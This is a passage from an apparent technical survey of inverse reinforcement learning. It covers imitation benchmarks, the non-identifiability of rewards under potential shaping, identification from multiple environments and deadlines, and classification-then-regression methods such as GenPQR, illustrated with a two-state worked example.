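Garg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between learned and true rewards on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. This is strong evidence of recovery for the transitions they compared, but correlation ignores scale and constants, and the result is little evidence about other transitions. They acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which prevents simple transfer. They found good generalisation when starting states and goals changed, but these changes are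 milder than a change in dynamics.

IQ-Learn did very well as an imitation method. These are the scores after training with one expert run and practice in the environment. DAC is a version of GAIL that reuses old data, and ValueDICE estimates the ratio between the expert's visits and the learner's.

| Task | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,252.5 | 3,305.1 | 3,312.1 | 3,546.4 | 3,532.7 |
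| Half-Cheetah | 3,080.0 | 4,080.6 | 3,835.6 | 5,076.6 | 5,098.3 |
| Walker | 4,013.7 | 4,107.9 | 3,842.6 | 5,134.0 | 5,274.5 |
| Ant | 2,299.1 | 1,437.5 | 1,806.3 | 4,362.9 | 4,700.0 |
| Humanoid | 232.6 | 380.5 | 644.5 | 5,227.1 | 5,312.8 |

The comparison leaves out behavioral cloning, so it doesn't show how much the penalty and the practice contribute. Garg and colleagues did include cloning in three simpler tasks without practice, and IQ-Learn beat it there.

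### When practice beats cloning

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, explained when methods like GAIL should outperform cloning. Consider a task of $T$ steps without discounting, with rewards between −1 and 1. The return that the learner loses can be written in two ways:

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^T\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[r(s_t,a_t)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(s_t,a_t)\big]\Big)=\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[Q^\pi_t(s_t,a_t)-V^\pi_t(s_t)\big].$$

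The middle expression compares the average reward along the learner's path with the average along the expert's. If the two differ by at most $\epsilon$ per step under every reward function in the allowed class, the loss is at most $\epsilon T$. GAIL uses this comparison, which requires running the learner.

The expression on the right needs only states that the expert visited, so it suits cloning and other methods in which the learner does not practice. But an action value can be as large as $T$, and an error that is a fraction $\epsilon$ of this range can add as much as $\epsilon T$ to the loss at each step, so the total loss can reach order $\epsilon T^2$. A learner that can ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches itself has a third option, with a loss of order $\epsilon HT$, where $H$ bounds the loss from one wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards.

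For example, suppose an expert in the two-state example starts in B and always stays, while a clone has a 0.1% chance of leaving B by mistake at each step there. The expert's recording contains nothing about A, so suppose the clone stays in A once it arrives. Over 100 steps, it loses an average of 4.9 of the 100 available rewards. Over 1,000 steps, it loses 368 of 1,000, about 75 times as much for a task ten times as long. If the clone returned from A at once, it would lose two rewards per mistake, or an average of about 0.2 over 100 steps and 2 over 1,000.

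Cloning should therefore be good enough when tasks are short, mistakes are easy to undo, or the expert's recordings include recoveries. Practice matters most when small mistakes lead to unfamiliar states, which may be why GAIL had such a large lead on the humanoid. Learning a reward does not give this advantage to a method that trains only on the expert's recordings. Kang cites experiments by Ziniu Li and colleagues (2022) in which differences in network design and regularisation fully explained the lead that ValueDICE, trained without practice, had over a strong cloning baseline.

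Practice can take many attempts, because the learner has to explore. If a reward arrives only after 20 correct binary choices in a row, random exploration succeeds about once in a million attempts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy and colleagues, 2023) instead starts the learner in states from the expert's recordings. For those 20 choices, the learner can begin one choice from the end and work backwards, which takes at most 40 attempts. In the worst case, this reduces the amount of practice from exponential to polynomial in the horizon. But a learner that practises only from the expert's states may not learn to recover from its own mistakes, so its errors can again grow with the square of the horizon. Mixing these starts with ordinary ones balances the two problems. The experiments measured imitation on continuous control tasks.

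### Stability and offline data

Work since 2023 has mostly tried to make reward learning more stable or to remove the need for practice in the environment. Kang describes an offline method by Zeng and colleagues (2023) that first fits a model of the transitions to the recordings. It then alternates between soft planning in the model and reward updates that raise the likelihood of the expert's actions. The planner lowers the values of actions that the data don't cover, since the model is unreliable for those actions. Kang regards this penalty as the one substantive addition to Hotz and Miller's approach, which also depends on estimated transitions.

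*BiCQL-ML* (2025) uses no explicit policy. It alternates between fitting a cautious Q-function for the current reward and changing the reward to raise the values of the expert's actions relative to other actions. The paper tests both reward recovery and the performance of the resulting policies on standard offline benchmarks. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the alternation by training each component once.

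Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization, or PIRO (2025), keeps the alternation but limits how far each update can move the reward. In the underlying theory, each update maximises a lower bound that equals the likelihood at the current reward, so an exact update cannot lower the likelihood. The tests covered imitation and reward recovery on simulated robots, as well as a model of real animal behaviour. The guarantee addresses the instability of adversarial training, but a shaped reward has the same likelihood as the original, so a rising likelihood can't show which one the method has found.

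## Which rewards behaviour can identify (1999 to 2026)

Even a perfect fit to unlimited data leaves many rewards that explain the expert equally well. Bellman's equation, rearranged, shows which ones. The value of an action is the value of its state minus the action's advantage gap, so every reward satisfies

$$r(s,a)=v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')-g(s,a),$$

where $v$ holds the optimal state values and $g(s,a)$ is the advantage gap of action $a$. The formula also works in reverse. Choose any state values, and any gaps that are never negative and equal zero for at least one action in each state, and it returns a reward with exactly those optimal values and gaps. Behaviour in one environment carries information only about the gaps, so the state values stay free unless some further assumption fixes them.

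### An expert who never errs

The choices of an exactly optimal expert show only that the chosen action has a gap of zero. The other gaps could be anything from zero upwards. In the two-state example this leaves four free numbers, the two state values and the gaps for the two wrong actions, which is as many as the reward table has entries. All of these rewards fit the expert who moves in A and stays in B:

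| Reward | Value of A | Value of B | Gap, staying in A | Gap, leaving B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True reward | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| False reward (also 1 for moving out of A) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| True reward with a potential of 2 on B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The last row is an example of potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$, for some function $\Phi$ of the state. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied shaping as a way to speed up ordinary reinforcement learning with extra rewards for progress. But if an agent gets a bonus for each step towards the goal and no penalty for steps away from it, it can go back and forth collecting bonuses forever. With potential shaping, the agent loses on the way out whatever it gained on the way in. The additions along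 a path cancel, just as the advantage gaps did, and every policy's return from $s_0$ changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$.

Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, as does multiplying the reward by a positive number. Any other change alters the set of optimal policies in some environment. But an observer who sees one expert in one known environment faces much more ambiguity than these two changes create. The false reward in the table has gaps that are not proportional to those of the true one, so no combination of scaling and shaping turns one into the other.

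### A softmax expert

An expert who makes noisy choices gives away more. If the temperature is $\eta$, the soft gap of an action is $-\eta\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, so the frequencies of the expert's actions reveal every gap, including those of bad actions. Only the state values remain free. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the rewards that produce the policy $\pi_E$ are exactly those of the form

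$$r(s,a)=\eta\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

with one such reward for every choice of $v$.

The proof is short. Take any $v$, define $r$ by the formula, and use $v$ as a guess for the soft state values. The action values are then $v(s)+\eta\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, and their soft maximum is

$$\eta\log\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\frac{v(s)+\eta\log\pi_E(a\mid s)}{\eta}\Big)=v(s)+\eta\log\sum_a\pi_E(a\mid s)=v(s).$$

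The guess therefore solves the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution because each sweep shrinks errors by the factor $\gamma$. So $v$ is the soft value function, and the softmax rule returns $\pi_E$. Conversely, any reward that produces $\pi_E$ has a soft value function, and substituting that function for $v$ recovers the reward. Two rewards with values $v$ and $v'$ differ by potential shaping with $\Phi=v-v'$. The rewards that fit a softmax expert perfectly therefore form a single equivalence class under potential shaping.

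Setting $v=0$ gives the log-policy reward $\eta\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, the one that makes reward learning equivalent to cloning. Its entries are the negatives of the expert's soft gaps. No amount of data from this environment can distinguish it from the true reward.

In the two-state example, the reward table can change in two independent ways without changing the policy. One is to add a constant to all four rewards, which never affects behaviour. The other is to change the difference in potential between A and B. Cao and colleagues show that in general there is one such free direction per state.

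All of this assumes that the observer knows the temperature, the dynamics and the discount factor. If the temperature is unknown, so is the scale of the reward. An unknown discount factor is a bigger problem, because the formula returns a perfectly fitting reward for any $\gamma$, including zero. If rewards are unrestricted, an observer therefore can't tell from behaviour in one environment whether an expert looks ahead at all. Rust's evidence that Harold Zurcher planned for the future depended on a restricted reward, in which running costs rose steadily with mileage. With a free reward for every mileage band and action, a model in which Zurcher cared only about the current month would have fitted equally well.

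*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces with a finite horizon. It adds another source of ambiguity, because rewards can also change freely at state–action pairs that the expert reaches with probability zero. A finite problem has the same ambiguity whenever the expert cannot reach some state from where the recordings begin.

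### Reversing the controls

Whether shaping does harm depends on the environment in which someone uses the reward. Shaping the true reward with a potential of 2 on B gives the same reward as lowering a classifier's scores in B by 2 did. The next table compares the hard action values of the true reward and this shaped version, first in the original environment and then with the controls in A reversed.

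| Choice | True reward | Shaped reward | Original: true value | Original: shaped value | Reversed: true value | Reversed: shaped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, move | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B, move | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

After the reversal, the shaped reward gives pressing "move" in A a value of 2 and going to B a value of 0, so the planner stays in A and earns nothing, as before.

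This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' proof that shaping is safe in every environment, because their shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. It gives a reward of 1 for *arriving in B* from A. If the controls change so that the other button leads to B, pressing that button gets the reward, and the planner still goes to B. A reward table learned from behaviour instead has one number for each state and action. It gives a reward of 1 for *pressing "move"* because "move" used to lead to B, and it keeps giving that reward after the button stops working.

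*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* turns this into a general way to judge data. Each source of data, such as demonstrations or comparisons between trajectories, leaves some set of reward changes undetected. For each use of a reward, some set of changes is harmless. A source is good enough for a use if every change it leaves undetected is harmless for that use. The paper orders sources and uses by these sets. Combining sources helps because a change then goes undetected only if none of them can detect it.

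By this standard, softmax demonstrations are enough to compare any policies in the environment where the expert acted. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that the log-policy reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies there. For example, starting from B, staying forever earns 2 more than leaving and never coming back. Under the log-policy reward, the returns are −0.46 and −2.46, which also differ by 2. An engineer who wants to rank several controllers for the same machine can therefore clone the expert's policy and use its log-probabilities as the reward.

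The guarantee also fails when the discount factor changes, as it does when the dynamics change. A potential of −2 on B makes the reward −1 for moving out of A and 2 for either action in B. With the original discount factor of 0.5, a planner still moves to B and stays there. With a discount factor of 0.2, moving from A is worth $-1+0.2\times2.5=-0.5$ and staying is worth 0, so the planner never leaves A. Under the true reward, moving to B is best at any positive discount factor.

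### Two environments, four equations

The damage after the reversal also points to a remedy, which is to watch the expert in both worlds. Suppose two rewards both fit softmax data from the original world and from the world with reversed controls in A. Their difference must then be potential shaping in each world. Let $w$ be the difference in soft state values in the original world, and $u$ the difference in the reversed one. Each state–action pair gives an equation, with the original world on the left:

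$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A, move:}\quad & w_A-0.5\,w_B=u_A-0.5\,u_A\\
\text{A, stay:}\quad & w_A-0.5\,w_A=u_A-0.5\,u_B\\
\text{B, stay:}\quad & w_B-0.5\,w_B=u_B-0.5\,u_B\\
\text{B, move:}\quad & w_B-0.5\,w_A=u_B-0.5\,u_A
\end{aligned}$$

The third equation gives $w_B=u_B$, and the fourth then gives $w_A=u_A$. Substituting these into the first gives $w_A=w_B$, and the second is redundant. Both differences therefore equal the same constant $c$ in every state, so the two rewards differ only by an additive constant, $0.5c$.

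The same equations recover the reward from data. At temperature 1, the expert moves in A with probability 0.586 in the original world and presses "stay" with that probability in the reversed one, while behaviour in B is the same in both. Equating the two formulas for the reward of moving in A gives

$$0.5\,(v_B-v_A)=\log\frac{0.586}{0.414}=0.348,$$

so B is worth 0.697 more than A. Putting this back into Cao and colleagues' formula makes three of the four rewards equal and the reward for staying in B higher by exactly 1.

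Cao and colleagues prove the general version for two softmax experts who share a reward but face different dynamics or discount factors. The data identify the reward up to a constant if the only shaping terms common to both environments are constants. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the same condition from its results on shaping.

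Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the condition easy to check. They stack the equations for all actions into one matrix,

$$\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_{|\mathcal A|}} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_{|\mathcal A|}}\end{pmatrix},$$

where $T^i_a$ holds the transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The data identify the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank $2|\mathcal S|-1$. There are $2|\mathcal S|$ unknown values, and the constant always uses up one. In the two-state example the rank is 3, as it should be.

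A second discount factor can replace a second set of dynamics, but the differences between the actions' transition matrices must then have rank $|\mathcal S|-1$ when stacked. The two-state example meets this condition, so observing a patient and an impatient agent with the same reward would also identify that reward. Rolland and colleagues note that this is also the condition for identifying a reward from a single expert when the reward depends only on the state, a restriction AIRL relies on.

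In each of 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, two environments gave the required rank of 35. On a grid of 100 cells, observing experts at two noise levels (20% and 40%), or at one noise level with two discount factors, was enough. So the rank condition isn't hard to meet when actions influence everything in the state.

### Things nobody controls

Observing experts in different environments often isn't enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough if part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state, as the weather does for a sailor or the economy for an investor. For example, adding a bonus for windy days to a sailor's reward doesn't change the sailor's choices, because the sailor gets the bonus whatever they do. This is true however the wind behaves in each environment.

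The same argument suggests that this ambiguity is often harmless. If nobody can influence the wind in the new environment either, a planner with the spurious bonus will still act correctly. Rolland and colleagues show that two experts are enough for a third environment exactly when observing a third expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. Otherwise, some reward fits both observed experts but leads to a suboptimal policy in the third environment.

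Rolland and colleagues tested this on a windy grid with 400 states. The reward never became identifiable, but after four experts with different wind patterns, a fifth added nothing, and the learned reward gave the optimal policy under new wind patterns. In a model of a firm that invests while its productivity fluctuates at random, the matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed for identification. Two experts who faced productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 were still enough to predict behaviour with shocks of 0.6. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, all known quantities, they recovered it exactly, with no unknown constant, because those features can't express a constant bonus.

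Predicting the firm's behaviour therefore required much less information than knowing its reward. The spurious bonus would matter only in an environment where the agent could influence what was previously outside its control, for instance by taking shelter from the wind.

### When one environment is enough

A deadline can distinguish between rewards, as a second environment can. Suppose the expert, at temperature 1, starts in A with two decisions left, and nothing counts afterwards. The choice probabilities at the last decision then depend only on immediate rewards. An expert in A at that point moves half the time under the true reward and 73% of the time under the shaped reward, which gives 1 for moving. The final choices can therefore distinguish the two rewards, even though an endless record of choices made without a deadline could not.

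An observer can use the earlier decision to compare the states. At the last step, being in A is worth $\log2=0.693$ and being in B is worth $\log(1+e)=1.313$. The expert in A therefore moves with probability 0.577 at the first decision, and an observer can calculate the difference between the two values from how often the expert moves. That difference and the final choices together determine all four rewards up to a constant.

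*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) shows when this works in general. It assumes a softmax expert, deterministic transitions, a finite horizon, and a reward that stays the same over time. Under these assumptions, the probabilities of whole paths determine the total reward of every path from the start, up to a constant. Splitting these totals into rewards for single steps requires enough different paths.

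If the agent can get from any state–action pair to any other, the split is possible for a long enough horizon exactly when the lengths of the environment's loops have no common divisor greater than 1. One state where the agent can stay put is enough, since it creates a loop of length 1. If all loops have even length, the states fall into two groups that the agent visits alternately, like the day and night states on which AIRL fails, and the same ambiguity returns. Kim and colleagues give a fast test for this property. They also advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze to build the maze so that the mouse can stay put.

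The method can fail when transitions are random. If every action leads to a uniformly random state, an expert whose reward depends only on the state has no reason to prefer any action, so an observer cannot learn from the expert's actions which states are good. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random environments in which each state has at least as many distinct actions as it has possible next states. They also allow a reward at the deadline, if the observer knows that reward.

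This requires a stronger assumption about the expert. The observer must know when the deadline is and that the expert plans for it, and needs many recordings of the expert for each amount of time remaining. If the reward can change over time, all of the original ambiguity returns.

### How different the environments must be

Identification theorems assume that the observer knows the expert's policy exactly, but real recordings only give estimates of it. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how much this matters with an example that has two actions and two states, a good one with a reward of 1 and a bad one. In the first training environment, the next state is the bad one with probability 75%, whatever the agent does. In the second, the probability is 25%, except that one action in the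 bad state raises it slightly.

That slight effect satisfies Rolland and colleagues' rank condition, so perfect data would identify the reward. But the expert has almost no influence in either environment and chooses nearly at random, so the true reward with its sign reversed explains this behaviour almost as well. In a third environment, the agent can choose whether to leave the good state. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, a planner using the reversed reward leaves that state 64% of the time, compared with 34% under the true reward.

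Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank test with angles. The undetectable reward changes in each environment form a subspace, and the principal angles between two such subspaces measure how nearly they overlap. In the two-state example, each subspace is a line once constants are set aside. The line for the original world points in the direction $(1.5,\,0.5,\,-0.5,\,-1.5)$. These entries are changes to the rewards for moving in A, staying in A, staying in B and leaving B. Reversing the controls in A swaps the first two entries. The angle between the two lines then has cosine $4/5$, so it is about 37 degrees.

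Other second worlds give other angles:

| Second environment | Angle to the original | Effect of a small estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Controls in A reversed 10% of the time | 3.5° | multiplied by about 16 |
| Controls in A always reversed | 37° | multiplied by about 1.7 |
| Controls in both states reversed | 53° | multiplied by 1.25 |

The last column is one divided by the sine of the angle. If an error shifts one of two lines sideways, their crossing point moves by this multiple of the shift. All three second worlds pass the rank test, but matching the accuracy of a full reversal would take roughly 100 times as much data with an occasional fault in the controls, because errors shrink only with the square root of the sample size.

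Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a reward $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of environments if planning with it in any of them achieves a total of true reward and entropy within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. They prove that a reward under which the observed experts are nearly optimal transfers to any dynamics if two experts acted in sufficiently different environments, and to small changes in the dynamics if there was only one expert. They also give an algorithm that finds such a reward for $K$ experts in a number of steps proportional to $K^2/\hat\varepsilon^2$, where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the shortfall allowed for each expert. The guarantees require every policy to visit every state with at least some minimum probability, which is a demanding condition in a large environment.

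Rolland and colleagues also show that a rank test on estimated dynamics is safe only if the second-smallest singular value of their matrix exceeds the estimation error by a factor that grows with the number of actions.

### Choosing where to watch

Some environments are much more informative than others, so an observer who can choose should pick the most informative ones. Villin and colleagues measure how informative an environment is by how strongly the expert's behaviour there responds to each possible change in the reward. They assume a softmax expert with a known temperature, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and a finite list of environments.

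After an initial round-robin phase, the worst loss over the list shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the list's length. For environments outside the list, an extra term remains no matter how many demonstrations are added. It comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the listed ones.

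The experiments used random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 available environments. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100. In the "even" sets, all pairs of environments differed by similar amounts, while in the "uneven" sets, some pairs were nearly identical and others very different.

| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
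|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a round-robin phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Round-robin throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Imitation made robust to changed dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learning, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

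With demonstrations from only one environment, reward learning transferred worse than cloning. This is unexpected under the usual argument that rewards transfer and policies don't, but it fits the theory, since one environment leaves the potential undetermined and a wrong potential can produce plans as bad as those in the two-state example. Reward learning transferred better than cloning only with demonstrations from several environments. Actively choosing those environments then helped a lot if many were redundant, but little if all were about equally informative.

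The round-robin phase, which the proof needs, made the results slightly worse. In a second test with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes actively from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that round-robin reached with 100. The active method often picked mazes whose goals were walled off. An expert with no reachable goal wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable cells have the same reward. Successful runs to a goal reveal this less directly. All of these problems were small enough to solve exactly, and Villin and colleagues leave larger problems, with rewards represented by neural networks, to future work.

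### Transfer with one source environment

Often the expert can be observed in only one environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, instead assumes a normalisation, such as a known reward for one action in each state, which picks a single reward from the equivalence class. The remaining problem is statistical. The obvious procedure estimates the reward from the source environment and plans in the target environment as if that estimate were correct, so any estimation error carries over into the plan.

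Their alternative solves the Bellman equations of both environments as one system, so the source estimate can adjust to what matters in the target. The two procedures give the same answer with unlimited data, but with limited data they respond differently to errors in solving the source equation. A small error of size $\epsilon$ changes the target values in proportion to $\epsilon$ in the step-by-step procedure, but in the joint procedure this effect cancels and only smaller terms remain. Errors in estimating the transition probabilities of either environment affect both procedures. A simulation of sepsis treatment agreed with this comparison.

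Joint estimation requires source recordings that cover the states and actions that matter under the target policy. Otherwise, the correction from the target back to the source becomes unreliable. For example, recordings of drivers on a closed track who never brake on ice provide little help with icy streets, whichever procedure is used. Both procedures estimate the same normalised reward, so a wrong normalisation leads both to the same wrong plan, and the source data don't reveal the error.

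## Recovering a reward by classification and then regression (2020 to 2026)

Observing a softmax expert in one environment leaves one number per state undetermined, the value of that state. A normalisation fixes the reward of one action in each state, for instance by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. The economists Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that the expert's choice probabilities, the transition probabilities and the discount factor then determine all the other rewards. Since 2020, machine-learning researchers have turned this result into methods that need only a classifier and a regression.

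### One action with a known reward

The action with the known reward is the anchor action. Typical anchors are not buying, not entering a market or keeping things as they are. Kang gives a short proof of Magnac and Thesmar's result. At temperature 1, every reward that fits a softmax expert has the form $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a]$ for some state values $v$. Write $a^\dagger$ for the anchor action and $g(s)$ for its known reward. Applying the formula to the anchor and rearranging gives

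$$v(s)=g(s)-\log\pi_E(a^\dagger\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a^\dagger)\,v(s').$$

This is the Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action and collects $g-\log\pi_E$ at each step, so it has exactly one solution, $v$. Substituting $v$ into the formula gives the reward of every other action.

Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020), in *Deep PQR*, built a neural-network method on this result. The name DeepPQR stands for the order in which it estimates things:

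1. Policy: run AIRL on the recordings, keep its policy and discard its reward.
2. Q-function: estimate the value of the anchor action by repeated regression on the transitions where the expert took it. The differences in log-probability then give the values of the other actions.
3. Reward: train another network to predict the value of the next state, and subtract its discounted prediction from the action value.

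Unlike AIRL's own reward, this one may depend on the action, and transitions may be random. In simulations with 5 to 40 state variables and a nonlinear reward, DeepPQR recovered the reward more accurately than AIRL, maximum entropy IRL and a method that assumes a linear reward. Geng and colleagues shifted the other methods' estimates so that they also gave the anchor action zero reward, which makes the comparison fairer. When the true reward depended only on the state and they picked an anchor at random, AIRL did better than DeepPQR.

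Geng and colleagues also applied DeepPQR to 11 airlines' decisions about which of 1,770 city-pair markets to enter, with staying out as the anchor. The five markets with the highest estimated rewards for American Airlines all involved Dallas, which is plausible because Dallas is its largest hub. The model also predicted entry in January 2015 better than the linear method did. But when they raised the number of non-stop competitors in the model from 5 to 9, it predicted that American would be more likely to enter and most other airlines less likely. They suspect that something missing from the data, such as demand, attracts both American and its competitors.

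The anchor is questionable here too. One state variable records whether the airline already flies the route. If it does, staying out means withdrawing, which may bring costs or savings, so the reward for staying out may not be zero.

### GenPQR in three steps

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, first posted in September 2025, generalises the normalisation and simplifies the procedure. In place of a single anchor action, the user chooses a reference policy $\mu$ and states its average reward in each state:

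$$\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=g(s).$$

An anchor action is the special case where $\mu$ always takes that action. The anchor may also differ from state to state. If $\mu$ instead weights all actions equally, it fixes the plain average of the rewards. In medicine, $\mu$ could be standard care, with $g$ estimated from historical outcomes.

The method, GenPQR, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's actions, and take the logarithm of its probabilities, $\hat u(s,a)=\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)$.
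2. Evaluate the reference policy as if the reward were $\hat u-g$. Starting from $Q=0$, compute a target for each recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$,
$$y=\hat u(s,a)-g(s)+\gamma\sum_b\mu(b\mid s')\,Q(s',b),$$
fit a regression that predicts $y$ from $(s,a)$, use it as the new $Q$, and repeat.
3. Return the reward
$$\hat r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_b\mu(b\mid s)\,Q(s,b)+g(s).$$

The reward is therefore the advantage of each action over the reference policy, plus the known average. CSI also classified and then regressed, but it took the level of its scores in each state from the classifier, whereas GenPQR sets that level through the normalisation. The regression averages over random next states, so GenPQR needs no estimate of the transition probabilities. Step 2 is ordinary policy evaluation with a fixed $\mu$, so it requires no search for an optimal policy.

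The first main theorem applies when the expert takes every action with positive probability. Exactly one reward then satisfies the normalisation and reproduces the expert's policy, and step 3 returns it when the first two steps are exact. A user who later prefers another normalisation can keep the classifier and repeat only the last two steps.

### The two-state expert, inverted by hand

The two-state expert at temperature 1 moves in A with probability 0.586 and stays in B with probability 0.794. Take "move" as the anchor, with a reward of zero. The reference policy then always moves, so its values $W$ satisfy

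$$W(A)=\log0.586+0.5\,W(B),\qquad W(B)=\log0.206+0.5\,W(A).$$

The logarithms are −0.534 and −1.579, and the solution is $W(A)=-1.765$ and $W(B)=-2.462$. These are the expert's soft values with the sign reversed. The next table lists, for each action, the log-probability plus half of $W$ at the next state, minus $W$ at the current state.

| State | Action | Log-probability | Action value $Q$ | Recovered reward |
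|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | move | −0.534 | −1.765 | 0 |
| A | stay | −0.882 | −1.765 | 0 |
| B | stay | −0.231 | −1.462 | 1 |
| B | move | −1.579 | −2.462 | 0 |

The last column is the true reward, including its scale. The inversion needed only two linear equations, but it also used the fact that moving earns nothing, which the recordings don't contain.

Other normalisations give different rewards from the same four probabilities. The last column of the next table shows what a planner using each reward chooses in A after the controls there are reversed.

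| Normalisation | A, move | A, stay | B, stay | B, move | Plan in A, controls reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Move" pays 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | go to B |
| "Stay" pays 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | remain in A |
| The two actions average 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.625 | −0.625 | go to B |

All three rewards reproduce the expert exactly in the original environment. The second is the shaped reward that keeps the planner stuck in A, and here it results from the ordinary-looking assumption that staying put earns no reward. The third is also incorrect, but it happens to give the right plan.

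An error in the anchor's assumed reward is harmless if it is the same in every state. If the true reward for moving were 3 in both states and the analyst assumed 0, every recovered reward would be 3 too low, and no plan would change. The error does harm when the anchor's reward varies between states in a way the analyst has missed, as the reward for staying does here.

Outcome data can replace the guess. Suppose a second data set gives the expert's average reward per step in each state, 0 in A and 0.794 in B, but not the actions. GenPQR then recovers the true reward by using the expert's policy as the reference policy and these averages as $g$, even if nobody knows which action gives zero reward.

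### When no normalisation is needed

The second main theorem shows that every reward that fits the expert gives the same difference in value between any two policies in the expert's own environment, so the log-policy reward from step 1 is enough to rank policies there. In the example, moving from A to B and staying there is worth 1 more than staying in A forever under all three rewards in the table. The two values are 1 and 0 under the first two rewards, and 0.75 and −0.25 under the third.

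Economists have made similar distinctions for other quantities. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) examines models of consumer choice and network formation. In these models, market shares and marginal effects don't depend on the normalisation, but levels of welfare and percentage changes in welfare generally do. An analyst could therefore report the absolute gain in consumer welfare from a policy, but describing it as "a gain of 10%" may depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. The paper recommends that analysts report the normalisation, the class of equivalent models and how each result depends on the choice of normalisation.

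### Experiments against DeepPQR

The GenPQR paper reuses DeepPQR's simulated environment, with five state variables, five actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an anchor action whose true reward is zero. Each recorded run lasts ten time steps. In the first experiment, both methods used the same policy estimate from AIRL, so they differed only in the later stages. The table shows the mean squared error of the recovered reward and its correlation with the true reward, averaged over 100 repetitions.

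| Recorded runs | Anchor's share of actions | DeepPQR: error | GenPQR: error | DeepPQR: correlation | GenPQR: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

GenPQR's lead is large when data on the anchor action are scarce and nearly disappears when they are plentiful. DeepPQR's regression for the anchor's value uses only the transitions where the expert chose the anchor action (311 in the first row), while GenPQR's regression uses all the transitions. GenPQR also took about 30% less time. A second experiment increased the number of actions from 5 to 40, with 2,500 runs throughout, which reduced the anchor transitions from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

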